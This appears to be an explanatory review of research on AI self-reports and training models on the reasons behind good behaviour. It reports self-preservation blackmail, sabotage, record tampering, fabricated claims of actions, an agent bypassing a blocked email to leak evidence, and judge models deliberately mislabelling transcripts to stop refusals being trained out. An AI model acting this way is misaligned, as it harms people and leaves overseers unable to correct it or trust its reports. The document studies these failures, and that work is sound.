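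Across more than 400,000 examples, Cheng and colleagues found that people generally preferred answers with a less human tone. In one dataset the difference was small, with the average scores of the preferred and rejected answers only 0.04 apart, or about 4% in the ratio of the two probabilities. In a further study, users said that pleasantries made answers longer and less informative. They also found it misleading when a model claimed to do something human, such as imagining the feeling of sun on skin.

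A model's description of its own personality is also a poor guide to how it behaves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues (2025) gave models personality questionnaires and then tested their behaviour. Post-training made the models' answers more stable and the correlations between their traits more like those found in people. But these self-reported traits didn't reliably predict what the models did. Telling a model to adopt a personality changed its description of itself as intended, but had only a small or inconsistent effect on its behaviour. For example, a model might describe itself as independent-minded and then give way as soon as a user wrongly contradicts it.

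People also describe themselves imperfectly, but they usually draw on a lifetime of behaviour they can partly remember. A model can learn from text how an agreeable person fills in a questionnaire without any such record of its own behaviour. Han and colleagues' results are what one would expect if post-training had taught the models to describe themselves consistently more thoroughly than it had taught them to act consistently.

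### Explanations and invented experiences

The same gap appears between how a model reaches an answer and how it explains that answer. In Anthropic's example of 36 + 59, Claude's explanation described carrying the 1, but the model had combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit. The explanation would teach a schoolchild addition better than an accurate account of the model's method would, and it is misleading only as evidence about the model.

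Claude's wrong explanation could matter to someone trying to predict the model's mistakes. Forgetting to carry the 1 makes this sum ten too low, giving 85. Combining a poor estimate with the right last digit could give either 85 or 105, and someone who believed Claude's explanation would have no reason to expect 105. People also misdescribe how they reach decisions, so a wrong explanation doesn't by itself make a model unlike them. But most people who say they carried the 1 did carry it, and listeners are used to relying on that.

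Models sometimes also report actions they couldn't have taken. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's o3 said it had run code on its own MacBook Pro and blamed an error on miscopying a number from the screen. A version of Claude running a vending machine business promised to deliver a customer's order in person, and described its outfit as "a navy blue blazer with a red tie". In a less extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained people's taste for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

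Under the persona selection model, these claims arise because the language model bases its assistant on human characters from its pretraining text. A programmer who explains a wrong number in a forum post may well have copied it from a laptop screen, so the language model is likely to produce the same excuse when the assistant has to explain a wrong number. The excuse is a good imitation of what a person would say, but it is false when the assistant gives it, whereas it would usually be true for a person.

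A model's confession can be equally unreliable. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a goal from a well-known story about an AI that destroys the world. The researchers think it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's training encouraged that goal. The model probably gave a secret that would be typical of an AI character.

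Human-like language can also accompany human-like behaviour, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse at the same time. If the two are linked, the model acted like a panicking person as well as writing like one. Marks and colleagues doubt that training rewarded these outbursts, since they seem to make the model play worse. The case doesn't show that Gemini felt anything, but a supervisor would have been right to treat the panicky language as a warning.

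### What a user can conclude from a human-like answer

How convincing a moral argument is gives only weak evidence of whether a person or a model wrote it. In *A moral Turing test*, people often had trouble telling GPT-3.5's justifications from human ones. They also agreed more with justifications they believed a person had written, regardless of the actual source, so sounding human can make advice more persuasive without making it better.

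Suppose a nurse finds out that a colleague has been recording patient checks he never made, and asks a chatbot whether to report him. It replies, "I've seen how painful these situations can be. No, I wouldn't report him yet. I'd talk to him first." It then mentions the patients' safety, the colleague's possible reasons and the risk of damaging trust on the ward.

The nurse can reasonably treat these as considerations that people often raise, because the model learnt from a lot of human writing about such problems. She can judge whether each one applies. But the chatbot hasn't seen any painful situations, so its first sentence is no reason to give the advice more weight. She also can't assume that most experienced nurses would say the same, since chat models have shown a stronger preference than people for doing nothing and for answering "no".

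She can check for that preference by starting a new conversation and asking whether she should keep quiet for now. If the chatbot answers "no" again, its two recommendations conflict and she should disregard both, though the considerations it raised may still be useful. She can also change a fact that should affect the advice, such as by adding that a patient came to harm after a missed check. If the advice stays the same, the chatbot may be responding to the general type of question instead of to her situation.

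Advice that passes both checks deserves more weight, but the reasons the chatbot gave may still not be what produced it. The checks also provide little evidence of what the same model would do as an agent in charge of the ward's records, where it might notice the false entries and do nothing about them. The nurse's decision may depend simply on her hospital's rules, which may require her to report false records and which she can look up without relying on the chatbot's judgement.

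## Training models on the reasons behind good behaviour

A model that gives good advice in a chat may still act badly as an agent, so developers want safety training that carries over to situations it didn't cover. In 2026 several research teams tried teaching models why an action is right as well as which action to take. Example answers usually fit more than one rule, and developers can use an explanation to show the model which rule they meant.

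### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic took up this approach after its models blackmailed people in tests. In one version, which the company published in 2025, a model handles email for a fictional organisation and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee called Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair. Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. In a typical run, the model called this an "ethical gray area" and went ahead because it couldn't serve American interests after a shutdown.

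Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations: safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, training for other abilities might have generalised badly, or safety training might not have covered this kind of situation. They think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. In a different kind of situation, it fell back on patterns it had learned in pretraining. The prompt read like the opening of a dramatic story about an AI, and in many such stories the AI turns on people.

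A related test gave some support to this diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and it did so significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". The rate was still quite high under its own name. Safety training had apparently tied good conduct partly to the character called Claude, although a rule against sabotage should apply whatever the AI is called.

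Kutasov and colleagues also found that models behaved better as reinforcement learning went on, which they take as evidence against the first two explanations. But this training used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result provides little evidence about whether training for programming or other abilities contributed to the blackmail.

One experiment tested the effect of broader coverage by adding tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions to existing chat-based safety tasks. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but the model improved faster on the agentic tests, by a small but significant amount. Perhaps the mere presence of tools had previously made a situation seem unlike those in safety training.

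### Refusals, reasons and advice

Training on situations like the tests reduced misalignment only modestly. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 answers in which the AI declined to act unethically, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The average misalignment rate on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to 15%.

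They then generated new answers with extra instructions that told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception, and leave final decisions to people. They removed these instructions before training and again kept only answers in which the AI declined. Training on the best set of answers reduced the rate to about 3%.

The AI did the right thing in both sets but explained itself differently. In an answer from the first set, an AI that inspects ships' propellers mostly discussed whether it or a rival system kept ships safer, then said briefly that sabotage would compromise its integrity. In an answer from the second, an AI with a chance to alter performance data reasoned that doing so would falsify records. It thought the comparison with its rival was unfair and decided to say so through proper channels. That reasoning would apply equally well to many situations that don't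 involve performance data.

The most efficient training data didn't resemble the tests. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one example, which involves no threat to shut down an AI, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number. It asks what went wrong when an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to make human approval faster.

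| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, in which the AI declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies in which the AI also reasons about its values | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

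The advice was therefore about 28 times as efficient as the near-copies. After this training, a model in Kyle's scenario listed five options, including blackmail, and chose to comply because the company's leaders had made a legitimate decision. It added that people should shut down an AI that is willing to blackmail them to avoid a shutdown.

Training on advice about ethical dilemmas did not help much by itself. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of its constitution, the document that describes the character and values Anthropic wants it to have, and rewrote the answer to fit better. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly lower than with no extra training.

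This clearly shows that the quality of the answers matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons in them. Rewriting may also have improved the advice itself or made it more consistent. A stricter experiment would keep every decision the same and replace the explanations with irrelevant ones of equal length, much as David and colleagues paired correct mathematical answers with reasoning from other questions.

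Training on near-copies could also hide the problem from developers who relied on the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released Claude models that Anthropic trained this way. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in that test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. In the experiments, too, training on near-copies lowered the score on the tests but not on a broader automated audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall score on that audit.

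Sonnet 4.5's good score also seems to have depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

### Teaching values through documents and stories

If pretraining gave the model its bad expectations, more pretraining-style text might correct them. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with synthetic document training. Claude wrote blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about its constitution, including some critical ones, and stories about AIs that lived up to it. The researchers trained a base model on these documents and then on a general set of chats. With a large collection that emphasised the stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although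 the stories weren't about blackmail. The rate was still falling when the collection reached about 350 million tokens. These rates aren't comparable with the 22% and 3% above, which are averages over three tests for a model that had completed full post-training.

Models learned the constitution better from documents than from chats. When the researchers turned each document into a user's question and an assistant's answer, the resulting models remembered less and made things up more often. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns most of its facts from documents, whereas it may learn from unfamiliar claims in chat answers that the assistant makes things up. Schulman makes a similar argument about annotators who know more than the model.

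Stories can also show what a character is thinking as it decides what to do. About 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) portrayed an AI with good "mental health", which set boundaries, coped with self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding them to the other documents cut rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

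The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these benefits would survive training that rewards cheating, like the training in Anthropic's study of reward hacking.

### One set of cheeses, two sets of values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested more directly whether explanations change what a model learns from examples. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model reads machine-written documents that discuss the spec. A small experiment with cheese shows how it works:

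1. The researchers wrote chats in which an assistant stated preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The preferences fitted a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or no wider value at all.
2. They wrote two specs. One explained the preferences by the value of affordability and the other by pro-American values.
3. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about the first spec, and another copy on documents about the second.
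4. They fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same cheese chats.
5. They asked both copies about subjects that the chats had never mentioned.

The first copy preferred more affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both were trained on the same cheese chats, so the difference must have come from the documents. The chats also mattered, because copies that had read the documents but received only general chat training showed the values less strongly. The documents gave the model an interpretation of the cheese chats, and training on those chats led it to act on that interpretation.

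The researchers then wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers tested two models from the Qwen family as email agents that discover they may be replaced and could prevent it by doing harm. The fine-tuning examples were all single chat exchanges, so the tests were very different from the training.

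| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 54% |
| Chat examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then chat examples | 5% | 7% |

The figures are average misalignment rates. The middle row is based on deliberative alignment, an earlier method that trains a model on reasoning about its spec as well as on the final answers. Training on documents and then on examples without written reasoning also did better than this baseline. This could help developers who want to avoid training a model's reasoning directly, since doing so can teach the model to leave what it is doing out of its reasoning.

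The documents' advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer if the examples contained no reasoning, but only 10 times fewer if they did. At the highest volumes, Qwen3 did about as well with reasoning examples alone, and both methods brought the rate close to zero. A harder test might still show a difference. For now, the evidence for the documents is strongest where good examples are scarce, and a company that already trains on huge amounts of reasoning might gain little from adding them.

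### When the documents made little difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports less encouraging results. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs behave well. They trained a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, and gave a third neither set. They then trained all three in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, with no safety training.

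On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on documents about good AIs at the top. On most of the more realistic chat tests, that copy did about as well as the one trained on documents about bad AIs, though it did better on a blackmail test and worse on a test of concern for people's well-being. Both copies matched or beat the third on every chat test, so training on documents about AI safety may have helped regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. All three copies had similar average scores on agentic tasks.

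The documents in the OpenAI experiment included the fictional AIs' reasons for their choices, so reasons alone aren't enough. But the documents didn't describe how the model being trained should behave, and they weren't followed by examples of good conduct. Li and colleagues found that neither documents nor examples alone came close to the effect of using both, which may explain much of the disagreement. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar combination for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and credits the chat examples with making the new traits persist outside the training setting.

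Later training can also remove the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage from documents about values disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction training. This finding is compatible with the lasting benefits that Anthropic saw, because Anthropic's later training also aimed at good behaviour. But it suggests that developers can't assume values taught early will last regardless of later training.

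### Explained values or detailed rules

Anthropic had chosen explanation over bare rules before either of its 2026 studies appeared. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept that clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot, and leave less room for manipulation. They want firm rules where mistakes would be very costly or the model's judgement may be unreliable. Otherwise they prefer to cultivate good judgement, because rules can't anticipate every situation and may do harm when a model follows them rigidly.

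They also worry about what a model might infer about itself from a rule. Suppose a model is trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't serve the person. It might conclude that it is the kind of AI that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and behave that way in other situations. This concern applies the persona account of generalisation to rules.

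Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using three specs with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third split them into many more detailed rules to match the second's length. Both longer specs led to less misbehaviour than the short one. The explanations did more than the detailed rules to reduce one fault, in which models reinterpreted their safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the short spec, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3 the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. The experiment gives some support to Anthropic's preference for explanations, but it also shows that making a short list of rules more detailed can reduce misbehaviour.

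Besides how well rules generalise, there is another argument for them. In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a member of OpenAI's alignment team, writing personally, argues that people can debate rules, decide on them, and then expect everyone to follow them, including those who disagree. OpenAI keeps a record of changes to its Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as a formal framework for model behaviour. If a model relies on its own judgement instead, it is harder to say who decided what it should do.

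The essay also points out that a copy of a model often sees only a fragment of a larger job, so it has much less context for its judgement than a human employee would. It argues that models should use moral intuition in unforeseen cases instead of following rules mechanically. Like a human judge, they should use it to interpret the rules, not to invent their own. The companies' models may differ less in practice than their documents do. When the author gave ChatGPT and Claude the same prompts, the answers were more similar than different.

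### Could a model just recite the reasons?

A model could learn to explain its values perfectly and still ignore them when it acts. Kutasov and colleagues tested for this by comparing many experimental models trained on different amounts and kinds of text about the constitution. Models that could recall more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed people less often. If the documents had taught only recitation, models with better recall should have blackmailed people just as often as the others.

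The check doesn't show why the models behaved better. Training on more documents might improve a model's recall of the constitution and separately make it predict that AIs will behave well, without the reasons affecting its decisions. Kutasov and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved factual recall without improving scores on the open-ended questions.

More worryingly, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The difference remained after training on good answers to such questions, and it was present even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn what Claude believes without fully identifying itself as Claude. Sonnet 4's worse behaviour under other names could have a similar cause.

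A reader of *Model Spec Midtraining* suggested that a model might recognise the documents as a description of what its developers wanted and decide to play along for now. The reader thought it safer to teach the spec before the model has any concept of itself. One of the researchers replied that this is the normal order, but that the tests on email agents used models that had already been trained as assistants. The researcher also accepted that a capable model might later work out that some of the documents were synthetic.

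The cheese experiment is better evidence that explanations affect more than what models recite, because changing the explanation changed the models' preferences on new subjects. But a model can state a preference without giving anything up. A harder test is whether it still follows its developers' reasoning when its values and its instructions conflict.

### Failures that remained in summer 2026

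Lynch and colleagues looked for such conflicts in simulated workplaces. Anthropic had used the new training methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5, and most of these models did fairly well when a company founder asked for help covering up a suspicious payment. Sonnet 4.6 tampered with the records in none of 20 runs, Opus 4.8 in one and Opus 4.6 in eight, compared with 17 for GPT-5.4 and all 20 for DeepSeek V4. With so few runs, a model that never tampered could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

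In another simulation, Opus 4.5 worked for a fictional safety team at Anthropic and discovered that the company was about to overstate how well a new model resisted attacks. It told its superiors, who reviewed the evidence and told it to drop the matter, which it did at first. After the launch, a colleague resigned and the evidence disappeared from a shared drive. Opus 4.5 then tried to email an outside audit team. When the system blocked the email, Opus 4.5 turned to a frightened junior employee. It gave her the evidence, listed ways to reach outsiders, and helped her write an innocent-looking question for a channel that other companies could read.

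The model's concern was legitimate, and it had warned her about the risk to her job and said it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career. But under the constitution, Claude should choose the most cautious option, such as objecting or declining to continue, when it disagrees with its instructions. The model could explain those limits and had accepted them earlier in the conversation.

The clearest failures came from a simpler experiment, in which models judged transcripts of another model's work. In all 18 transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction to help with either experiments meant to distress AI systems or surveillance of citizens. The judges had to say whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The judges were also told in the prompt that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar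 behaviour in future models.

Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time and Opus 4.8 74.4% of the time. In some of their written reasoning, they wrote that the model in the transcript had refused, then chose "compliant" to stop developers from training the refusal away. When the prompt said that developers would instead train against transcripts labelled "compliant", the error rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answer were the same, so the expected consequences must have changed the labels.

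Models from other companies mislabelled between 1.1% and 14.4% of the transcripts. Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models were especially likely to approve of, so these results don't show that the other companies' models are more reliable judges in general. They also designed many of their workplace scenarios by trial and error on particular models, which makes comparisons between companies unreliable in those scenarios too.

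A model that could only recite its values would have no reason to falsify a label to protect them, so the judges' behaviour suggests that Claude's values do influence its actions. The experiment can't show whether those values came from training on the constitution. But Askell and colleagues ask Claude to put support for human oversight above its other ethical concerns, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. A judge that misreports a refusal in order to influence later training reverses that priority.

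The judges did much better when Lynch and colleagues added a definition to the instructions that counted any refusal as non-compliant, however ethical the motive. Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because it now declined to give a label, which its constitution permits. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time. Some judges still tried to get around the definition. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 treated the "operator" as Anthropic, whose wishes the refusal had followed.

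In a separate version with the original, looser definition, the researchers offered "decline to label" as a third answer. Most answers from the Claude judges then took this option, but Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 26.7% of the time. In those cases, the models chose to mislead the people relying on them when they could have objected openly without penalty.
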